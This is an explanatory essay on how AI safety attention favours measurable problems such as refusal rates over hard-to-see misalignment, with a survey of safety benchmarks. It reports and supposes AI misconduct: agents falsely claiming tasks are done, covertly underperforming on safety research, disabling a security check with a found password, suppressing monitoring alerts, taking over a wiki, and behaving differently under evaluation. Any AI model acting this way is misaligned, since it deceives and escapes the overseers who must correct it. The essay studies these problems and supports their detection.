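# Legibility bias in AI safety: why measurable problems get attention and hard-to-measure misalignment goes unmonitored

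## What is legibility bias, and which kinds of misalignment are hard to see?

Legibility bias is the tendency to focus on safety problems that show up in tests or incidents and neglect those that are harder to see. Critics attribute it to AI developers, funders and regulators. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot a thousand requests for help with a crime, and it declines 987. A chief executive, journalist or senator can understand this 98.7% refusal rate without any training. Suppose the same chatbot also falsely reports that it has finished a task in about one in a million ordinary conversations. A test of a thousand conversations would almost never catch this, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily.

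The 98.7% is a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The thousand requests and the rule for scoring the replies form a benchmark, a fixed test that lets developers compare models. In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs acting in their place deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked.

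Monitoring means observing a system in actual use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes inspecting a running system from the wider work of tracking its effects and gathering feedback after release. Neither guarantees that anyone will step in on time. In *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for software developers who build on its models, OpenAI notes that its monitor runs asynchronously, so an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as running programs or editing files) may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo completed actions.

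An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve. Refusal rates are only loosely related to misalignment, because a chatbot that helps a burglar plan a break-in is doing what its user wants, which is usually called misuse. A chatbot that falsely reports finishing a task is misaligned, because the false report does not serve anyone who gave it instructions. Misalignment is illegible when current tests and monitoring do not reveal it, so a better test can make the same behaviour legible later.

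### From the streetlight to the state

The idea behind the term comes from an old joke about a man who searches for something under a streetlight, though he knows he lost it elsewhere, because the light is better there. The mailing-list post *Joke: I'm looking here because the light is better* reproduces a version from the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life*, in which a Mr Snoop hunts for a five-dollar bill one block from where he dropped it. Versions in which the searcher is a drunk go back at least to the 1920s. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called the habit of looking where the light is better "the principle of the drunkard's search" and complained that it spoiled much of the work in behavioural science.

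Searching where the light is can also make sense. The blog post *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) points out that scientists, unlike drunkards, build technology. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search a dark park would do better to assemble them under the lamp, where the parts are easy to see. A safety researcher could defend refusal tests in the same way, provided that the methods developed on them later work on harder problems, which they may not.

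The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments reorganise what they rule so that officials at a distance can read it. He arrived at the idea when he came to regard the forced settling of nomads as "a state's attempt to make a society legible" in order to tax and conscript people and prevent rebellion (quoted in the blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge*, 2010).

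Scott gave a more everyday example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town, Guilford, the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. People in four other towns also call their own roads to Durham the Durham Road. Locals manage well with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a name that refers to only one road, so the state calls the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77. Scott did not think legibility was bad in itself.

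Scott's cautionary example is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials reduced the forest to one figure, the yearly revenue from its timber, and left out fodder, fruit, medicines and nearly all the wildlife. Foresters then planted new forests to suit that figure, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. These forests were very profitable for almost a century, until they exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up and growth collapsed. Unlike the drunkard in the streetlight joke, who doesn't change the park, the foresters remade the forest to fit their measurements. Scott thought large companies were at least as prone to this as states.

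In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, applied the word "legible" to safety problems. He called problems legible if they are obvious or understandable to company leaders and government policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to release a system while such problems look unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. Dai acknowledged that legibility is a spectrum and that he had simplified it to two categories. He also expected that researchers and funders would tend to miss the problems leaders don't understand, and so neglect them.

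A legible problem is a safety problem that decision-makers can see and understand, usually because a test or an incident shows it. Attention to legible problems is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what their importance and tractability justify. One objection to Dai's framing depends on this condition. If people have discussed a problem for decades and nobody has managed to describe how it would end in disaster, that is some reason to think it won't. This objection is much stronger against old philosophical puzzles than against a fault that nobody has yet had a chance to observe.

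### Measured and understood are different things

The joke is about what people can measure or find, whereas Dai's definition is about what leaders understand. Leaders usually understand problems that can be measured, since a percentage is easy to explain, but they can also fail to understand a measurable problem or understand one that nobody can measure.

Experiments on models that pursue a goal against the wishes of the people in charge of them yield results that researchers can count and compare. One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, cited published research by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that recent models lie and even make threats to reach their goals. Yet *Regulating AI* (2026), which compared reports by AI committees in US states with a sample of papers from human-computer interaction and related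 fields, found that conflict between AI and human goals, or AI pursuing goals of its own, came up in 48% of the papers and in none of the committee reports. Experimental results had not been enough to get the subject into those reports. The study treats such frequencies as a rough proxy for attention, however, and a state committee may simply regard the matter as one for the federal government.

Conversely, an incident can help leaders understand a problem without any benchmark. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. By rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, they worked out that AI agents belonging to OpenAI had taken it over. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after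 agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. A problem can even become a recognised priority while researchers are still studying how to assess it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading among the research its contributors want done.

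The term "illegible reasoning" uses "illegible" in a different sense. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some researchers call this text illegible when people cannot follow it. The two senses are connected when a monitor relies on reading a model's reasoning, because garbled reasoning can then be one reason misalignment goes unseen.

### How misalignment escapes view

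Some misalignment is hard to see because it is rare. If a chatbot misreports a task once in a million conversations, the fault may be obvious to anyone who looks at the right conversation, but testers look at too few. Companies that monitor real use look at far more, but still find few cases. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents had analysed tens of millions of internal sessions by March 2026. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in ten thousand, set off a moderate alert, many of them because red-teamers had deliberately provoked the behaviour. None set off the most severe alert. These counts exclude any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

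Other misalignment emerges only over long tasks, which take an agent hours or days and many actions. Suppose an agent is told to repair a large piece of software. In the first hour it finds an administrator's password in an old file. In the fifth hour a security check blocks its progress, and it uses the password to switch the check off. Opening a file and changing a setting are both ordinary actions, so the problem is visible only in the trajectory, the whole sequence of the agent's actions. A test made up of single questions and answers doesn't cover that sequence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that "novel risks can emerge" as systems work for longer periods. Ball was commenting on an unreleased model that the company had withdrawn for further testing because of its behaviour in internal use. OpenAI has since published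 a series of Misalignment Reports, and one entry in the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concerns the suppression of monitoring alerts and the disabling of monitoring.

There is also misalignment that nobody has built a measure for. Suppose a company asks a model to design experiments that would expose flaws in AI systems, and the model deliberately produces designs that are competent but worse than it could have made. To measure the shortfall, the company would have to know how good the designs could have been, which is what it was using the model to find out. OpenAI's series also has an entry on this, *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*, so such behaviour can sometimes be detected. But detecting a case doesn't give developers a measure they can run on every new model.

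The main reason to distinguish these obstacles is that they need different remedies. More test runs help testers find a rare failure. They don't help if the failure takes forty hours to develop and each run stops after ten minutes, or if testers can't tell a bad result from a good one. The obstacles can also occur together, as when an agent misbehaves in one long task out of a hundred thousand and no existing score measures the misbehavior.

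A developer may not know that a measure is missing. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that however extensive the testing before release, "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. She proposes having reasoning models examine how users respond and infer from that what the system did wrong. The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require a list of failures drawn up in advance. But it does require users to react, and someone who receives a plausible but second-rate experiment may see nothing to complain about.

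### Attention, observation and decisions

People who discuss legibility bias tend to conflate three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that safety work concentrates on measurable problems more than their importance and tractability warrant. Testing this requires a count of the effort devoted to each problem, whether in papers, benchmarks, staff, money or the wording of laws. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers, of which 93.8% rely on automated metrics and 0.8% draw on deployed systems. But these figures describe methods, and a researcher can use an automated metric to study a well-hidden problem. The test also needs an independent measure of importance. Expert surveys such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are the obvious candidate, but an imperfect one. The panellist who cited Anthropic's experiments ranked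 misalignment among the very important risks partly because somebody had already demonstrated it. If experts' fears follow published demonstrations, their rankings will also be biased towards problems that are easier to see.

Another claim is that some misalignment occurs and goes unseen. This could be true even if everyone allocated attention perfectly, since some misalignment is hard to detect. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. The report's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell an evaluation from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and alter their behaviour accordingly. These are general reasons to suspect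 that misalignment goes unseen, but direct evidence is harder to get because unseen cases can't be counted. Cases discovered late, like the wiki, give a lower bound. Experimenters can get a better estimate by planting a known fault in a model and recording how often testers find it, although a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

The last claim is that companies and governments release, fund or permit things that they would not if they knew about the misalignment that is hard to see. Dai makes a claim of this kind in arguing that solving legible problems can hasten the release of systems whose illegible problems remain. Supporting such a claim would require a release or a rule based on results that showed no problems, misalignment that those results had missed, and good reason to think that the people responsible would have chosen differently had they known.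 A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would be a natural place to look because it records the basis for the decision.

The final condition is the hardest to meet. Leaders sometimes act on misalignment once they know of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. This counts against the view that only a benchmark score can make a company act. But the misalignment was already legible to Altman, so we cannot infer from this episode how OpenAI decides about problems it has not seen. And if leaders see a problem clearly but release the system anyway, under commercial pressure or because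 they accept the risk, the decision may be bad for reasons unrelated to legibility.

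## Why would attention go to what can be counted?

A company can neglect hard-to-measure misalignment even if everyone who works there thinks it's important. One explanation comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper on the economics of pay that studies what happens when an employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one.

### When only one task earns credit

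Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Economists had usually modelled work as a single activity, and in that case the supporters are right. But when a job has two parts, pay also affects how the worker divides attention between them.

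The model assumes that the worker can move attention freely between the two tasks and that how tired she gets depends only on the total. She enjoys working up to a point, so she will do some work for a fixed wage and needs extra pay only to do more. Any bonus is a fixed rate multiplied by measured performance. The employer values both tasks but cannot measure one of them at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. She can check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his care over details or the quality of his advice, and without these the job is worthless to her. If she offers a bonus for punctuality, he spends no time on details because it earns him nothing. If she pays a flat fee, he still works the hours he enjoys, and he is willing to divide them as she asks because he doesn't mind how he spends them. The best bonus is therefore zero, even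 though punctuality is valuable and measurable. The result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so it doesn't depend on sparing him an uncertain income.

Zero is the extreme case. More generally, the best bonus rate for the measured task is a fraction with a positive denominator and this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other. C₂₂ is the amount by which extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of doing more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the best bonus, and lowers it more when the unmeasured task is more valuable. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. A safety team would be in the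 second case if its software for running refusal tests also sped up its study of long tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much benefit a team can lose through misplaced credit. A safety team has 100 staff-weeks to split between a visible problem, which gets x weeks, and a hidden one, which gets y. The true benefit is √x + 2√y. The square roots mean each extra week on a problem achieves less than the week before, and the 2 means the hidden problem matters twice as much. The team does best when one more week would add the same benefit on either problem. This happens when y is four times x, so the visible problem gets 20 weeks and the hidden one gets 80, for a benefit of 22.4.

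Now suppose that managers give the team only a quarter of the credit its hidden work deserves. A team that wants credit will maximise √x + ½√y, so it chooses 80 weeks and 20. The true benefit falls to 17.9, a loss of 20%. Other discounts give other losses:

| Credit for hidden work | Weeks on visible / hidden problem | True benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 / 80 | 22.4 | none |
| Half | 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 5% |
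| A quarter | 80 / 20 | 17.9 | 20% |
| None | 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 55% |

Halving the credit moves 30 staff-weeks but reduces the benefit by only 5%, so a large distortion of attention need not do much harm. At 80/20 the harm is more serious, and moving one more week to the hidden problem would add about four times as much benefit there as the visible problem would lose. The formula also assumes that progress on one problem can make up for a lack of progress on the other. In the builder's case it can't, since a job done on time but without care is worth nothing. If the hidden problem is like that, the loss from ignoring it is far more than 55%.

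Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is mainly pay arrangements that fit their theory. People who ran franchised restaurants for chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, a manager with a large sales bonus would let the company's property run down, whereas a franchisee bears that loss personally. These arrangements support the theory's account of how employers set pay, but they do not directly show where workers put their attention.

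The homeowner knows that she wants careful work and can ask for it, but an AI company's leaders may not know that the hidden problem exists. If they don't, they have no reason to weaken the rewards for visible work. Leaders who do know could weaken those rewards or, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, split the job. One worker gets strong rewards for the tasks that are easy to measure, and another does the rest, with no measured task competing for attention.

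*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems themselves, with the developer as the employer and the AI system as the worker.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

Officials also turn to numbers when nobody rewards them for it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter attributed much of the growth of calculation in public life to distrust. His longest example is the American government engineers who planned dams and canals. They had firm views about which waterways suited such projects, and they had always settled plans partly by political negotiation. When the New Deal greatly expanded the work, critics and competitors challenged this way of planning. The engineers replied that their decisions were entirely a matter of calculating costs and benefits. Opponents held them to that standard in public hearings and lawsuits,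 which forced the engineers to turn makeshift calculations into formal rules. They did so reluctantly, and afterward they could not return to their earlier way of planning.

In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter says that doctors could until recently make exceptions as they saw fit, while accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so. They would have used their expertise flexibly if sceptical outsiders had not been watching them.

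An AI executive who delays a release because a senior researcher is uneasy about the model has to defend that researcher's judgement to investors, whereas one who approves it can cite a figure, such as a 98.7% refusal rate. Regulators have the same reason to prefer figures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a purely evidence-based approach to AI will neglect some issues because they are hard to study. It contrasts these with openly biased language from a chatbot, which testers can easily spot and developers can train against.

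Officials still have good reason not to rely on judgement instead. Porter points out that rules bind everyone equally, while a welfare office that let a few people decide by their own sense of need might favour applicants close to them. Outsiders have a similar reason to reject an AI company's unsupported assurance that its experts consider a model safe. Suspicion of AI companies, even when well founded, can therefore strengthen the preference for whatever those companies can measure.

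### What rankings did to law schools

An outside audience can change how an organisation works. The magazine U.S. News & World Report began publishing an annual issue on American graduate and professional schools in 1990. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how law schools responded to its rankings. One dean told Espeland and Sauder, "Almost everything we do now is prefaced by, 'How will this affect our ranking?'"

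Many schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores on the LSAT, the admission test, because the average score counts towards the ranking. Many also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for academics at other schools who might fill in the magazine's reputation survey. Careers staff spent more time tracking down every graduate's job status and less time advising students or contacting employers. Some felt torn over whether to tell a student to wait for a better job or take the first offer, which would let the school count that student as employed.

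The administrators often disagreed with what they were doing. They told Espeland and Sauder that the brochure money would have been better spent on salaries, scholarships or lower fees, and most admitted that they rarely read the brochures other schools sent them. But a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank, and every school that rose pushed another down, so no school wanted to be the only one to stop. An AI company that moved staff from a published safety benchmark to a problem with no published scores would also risk looking worse than its competitors, even if its leaders thought the move wise.

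Much of this evidence comes from people who resented the rankings and may blame the rankings for changes that also had other causes. Rankings also gave applicants comparisons they could not easily get elsewhere. Business schools, which half a dozen prominent publications rank, kept more freedom because each could build its reputation around the list that suited it. A measure's influence therefore seems to depend partly on whether there are alternatives to it.

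### Selection without intent

Research can drift towards measurable problems even if no researcher changes course to please anyone, because funders and journals influence whose work continues. The blog post *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield results quickly.

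The post adds a psychological cause, in which a researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees nowhere to start, flinches, and then finds reasons to work on an easier version. Both explanations are one author's opinions, and the post gives no count to support its assumption that most of the field works this way.

The staff-week example shows how selection could work. Suppose a funder starts from the best split, with 20 weeks for the visible problem and 80 for the hidden one, and each year divides the weeks in proportion to the previous year's recognised results. Hidden work still gets only a quarter of the credit it deserves. In the first year the two problems yield equal recognised results, so the next split is 50/50. In the following years the visible problem gets 67 weeks, then 74, then 77, and eventually 80. By following recognised results, the funder reaches the same split as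 the team that was seeking credit.

In a 2016 experiment cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Because assignment was random, harsher evaluators are unlikely to explain the difference. The result is at best indirect evidence that reviewers favor measurable work, since a novel proposal can also be easy to measure. The pressure to publish can also help research on hidden faults. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that academia may suit mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly because such research lends itself to papers.

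### Neglect and Goodhart's law

So far, the measured work has been real, and the harm has come from the work people left undone. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a different problem, which is that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, 2026).

Schools sometimes neglect what isn't measured and sometimes corrupt the measure itself. A teacher who drops creative thinking to drill arithmetic neglects something, but her pupils do get better at arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography class the answers to questions on the statewide test, so her pupils' scores would no longer have shown what they knew. Law schools that cut advice to students were neglecting them. The college that gave new graduates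 a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation was corrupting a measure, the share of alumni who give.

In the staff-week example, neglect alone lowers the true benefit from 22.4 to 17.9. If 40 of the 80 weeks spent on the visible problem go into raising its test score without fixing anything, the benefit falls further, to 15.3, while the score looks just as good.

This distinction affects which remedies work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several proposals, such as hiding test sets or continually changing them, to counter gaming and contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. These measures can make a refusal rate accurate again, but they can't reveal that a chatbot falsely reports finishing a task if the benchmark contains no tasks to finish.

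### When measurable problems deserve priority

The best defence of current priorities is that people make faster progress when they can measure it. If a test shows overnight whether a change has reduced harmful answers, a team can quickly drop a bad idea. Other groups can check the result, and newcomers can see which methods work. Without a test, a team may spend a year on a bad idea. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is wary of benchmarks but still calls them the main scaffolding of progress in AI research. *The Field of AI Alignment* strongly criticises the focus on easy problems but concedes that they could turn out to be the right ones.

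The same model can represent this defence. Assume the hidden problem is still twice as important, but work on it achieves only a quarter as much because it lacks feedback. The true benefit is now √x + ½√y, the same formula that the team seeking credit maximised earlier. The best split is 80/20, with a benefit of 11.2, while a 20/80 split would reduce the benefit to 8.9. So an observer can't tell whether a team is biased just from seeing it spend 80% of its time on a visible problem. That depends on whether the factor of a quarter describes what hidden work achieves or only the credit it gets.

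Both discounts can apply at once. If work on the hidden problem achieves half as much as it would with good feedback, the best split is 50/50, with a benefit of 14.1. If managers also give that work only a quarter of the credit it is due, the team spends about 94 weeks on the visible problem and the benefit falls to 12.1. The shift towards the visible problem is then partly sensible and partly bias, and the bias reduces the benefit by 14%.

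Low productivity also doesn't justify dropping the hidden problem entirely, at least when the first few weeks of work on a problem achieve the most. It might if research on the hidden problem achieved nothing until a team had spent 50 weeks on it, because a smaller effort would be wasted. The team should then either commit to more than 50 weeks or stay out.

The defence also weakens if the visible problem would have improved without the team. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present gains in general capability as safety progress by reporting safety metrics that rise with capability, and it suggests that researchers work on problems that will persist as models grow. If half the benefit of the visible work would have arrived anyway, the team's own contribution is ½√x + ½√y, and the best split is 50/50 even though hidden work is only a quarter as productive as it could be.

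Productivity can also change. Suppose the team first spends 10 weeks building a test for the hidden problem, and the test gives enough feedback to remove the handicap entirely. The team then divides the remaining 90 weeks 18/72 and achieves 21.2 instead of 11.2. It would still achieve more than 11.2 if the test took 70 weeks to build. This assumes that a test is possible and that the team could recognise a good one, which is doubtful when, for example, a model deliberately designs second-rate experiments.

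## What do existing safety tests and safety research cover?

Several research teams have counted safety benchmarks and papers, and most report that these focus on familiar risks. The figures depend heavily on what each team chose to count. For example, one team found no questions about AI systems evading human control in exam-style tests, while another found several benchmarks devoted to such behaviour among tests for AI agents.

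### Familiar risks and pass/fail scores

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and classified each by whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether researchers understand it. Of these, 170 (81%) test predefined risks that meet both conditions, using fixed triggers such as a stored set of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers anticipate but don't yet understand well, for instance by generating fresh jailbreaks automatically. Five cover phenomena that specialists have documented but safety testers usually overlook, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. In one, Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions, and the answers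 revealed unexpected tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The imbalance exists partly because a benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, so whoever writes it has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. That is hard to do for a failure nobody has imagined. People looking for unexpected failures usually use red-teaming or monitoring, and a count of benchmarks misses most of that work. A "known" failure can also be hard to see. A benchmark for a well-documented kind of deception would count among the 170, alongside tests for offensive language. The 81% therefore doesn't measure the share of testing that goes to legible problems.

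Yu and colleagues gathered papers from machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, and their definition of safety included fairness and privacy. They coded the benchmarks in batches, stopped finding new patterns after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding recurring flaws, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and they describe their counts as indicative trends.

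Their findings on scoring are more directly relevant to hidden misalignment. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. This counts a crude joke and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. 143 benchmarks (68%) consist of single exchanges, so they can't show misbehaviour that takes an agent many steps.

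### Similar refusal rates, different exposure

A refusal rate also leaves out how often real users make the requests in the test. Yu and colleagues propose a correction, which multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from early 2024, come from the AIR 2024 benchmark. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The last column below applies the result to a service that handles ten million requests a day.

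| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Requests not refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 110 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 690 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 12,000 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 115,000 |

The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but it complies with nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones, mostly because people make them 7.5 times as often.

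The paper's main table and appendix give different figures for violence and sexual content. The main table lists refusal rates of 80.6% for violence and 84.8% for sexual content. With those rates, the formula gives exposures of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but the table lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. The appendix reverses the refusal rates, and its results match the formula. The main table therefore seems to have swapped the two categories' rates and results but not their prevalences. Sexual content has the higher exposure either way, by a factor of about six with the main table's rates and ten with the appendix's.

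Yu and colleagues make a similar point with newer models in a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But they estimate that the OpenAI model would have 46,200 such conversations a month and the Anthropic model 2,300, because they put the two services' shares of teenage users at 59% and 3%. These rough estimates rest on an assumed number of conversations per user, and the AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

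The formula has its own weaknesses. People who let researchers collect their chats may not be typical users, and a model may refuse real requests more or less often than test prompts. The formula also measures how often something happens but not how bad it is.

A developer could use the formula to choose among problems it already measures, but not to assess false reports that a task is finished. Nobody requests such reports, so there are no requests to count or refuse, and someone would have to measure directly how often the reports occur. Suppose there are ten a day, as in the earlier chatbot example. On frequency alone, the developer should deal with the 115,000 sexual requests first. For the two problems to matter equally, each false report would have to do 11,500 times as much harm as each sexual request. That is implausible if the task was booking a restaurant, but less so if it was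 a safety test on the company's next model.

### No questions on evading oversight

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication and self-improvement, on autonomous AI research, or on the tendencies to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact.

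All these questions came from six benchmarks, most of them general. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59%, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 30%. The others were BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. As one would expect, law and chemistry exams contain no questions about whether a model would deceive its supervisors. A specialised test of such behaviour would have been missing however widely it was used, because the sample included only these six benchmarks.

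Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose influential benchmarks that big developers cite in public documents, and that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo. They argue that tests outside the public record can't support public accountability. This is a reasonable complaint about the evidence available to regulators, but it doesn't show that developers neglect these risks.

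Their selection also left out some specialised tests that developers disclose. Their survey of company documents lists SecureBio's biosecurity tests as used by both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the six benchmarks don't include them. The total of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities is therefore less informative than it looks.

The totals above zero can overstate what the benchmarks cover. The study counts 813 benchmark questions on misalignment, but most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can describe Kant's ethics correctly and still lie about its work. These 813 questions make up all but 31 of the 844 that Prandi and colleagues relate to loss of control over AI. Similarly, a wrong answer to an MMLU question counts towards hallucination even if the model simply lacked the relevant knowledge.

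Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, sorted the questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and the model's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect. Some labels are therefore wrong, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain why three categories had no questions at all. The choice of benchmarks is a much better explanation.

### Tests built for agents

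Specialised tests do exist. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test how safely agents behave when they can use tools or run programs. They grouped these by what puts pressure on the agent to misbehave:

| Source of pressure | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
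| Malicious content in web pages, emails or tool outputs | 13 | AgentDojo |
| Interaction with other agents | 9 | ColludeBench |
| Incentives built into the task | 8 | ODCV-Bench |
| The agent's own tendencies | 6 | Shutdown Resistance |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 | AgentHarm |

Li and colleagues conclude that the field tests external pressures disproportionately, because only six of 40 benchmarks (15%) directly examine tendencies such as scheming or resisting shutdown. That count relies on a narrow definition of misalignment, which leaves out some cases where agents use means that nobody approved. In ODCV-Bench, for example, agents may break ethical, legal or safety constraints under pressure to meet a performance target. Adding the eight benchmarks in this group brings the total to 14 (35%). The survey doesn't estimate how dangerous each source of pressure is, which we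 would need to know to judge whether either share is too small.

Tests of this kind are still appearing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misaligned agents, refers to an earlier suite, AgentMisalignment, which examines conflicts between goals and whether misaligned behaviour arises spontaneously.

The surveyed tests are also limited. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with stand-ins for real systems, and only one uses live systems. Just six let agents plan on their own and keep a memory between interactions, although a failure that builds up over a long task may depend on both. Benchmarks can also understate the risks they cover. Li and colleagues report consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks.

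A good score on one benchmark also does not imply a good score on another. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which was no more than they would expect by chance. Some disagreement is natural, since a model that refuses to help criminals may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email. With only four benchmarks, the comparison could also have missed a modest amount of agreement. Still, a company that tests only how its agents respond to harmful requests has little basis for assuming that they will behave well under other pressures.

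One researcher first judged which risks each benchmark in the survey covers. AI models then checked those judgements for mistakes, but Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't replace a second person classifying the benchmarks independently.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. These include AuditBench, which measures how well investigators uncover hidden behaviours in models, and CoT-Control, which tests whether models can control what they reveal in their written reasoning. Many benchmarks are not kept up to date after publication, and 137 have stale code repositories. Only seven count as popular, and 165 work only in English.

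The number of new benchmarks in the catalogue peaked at 57 in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. But Li and colleagues found that the number of agent benchmarks grew fastest in 2025. Researchers may be shifting from chatbots to agents, or the catalogue may not yet include all recent work.

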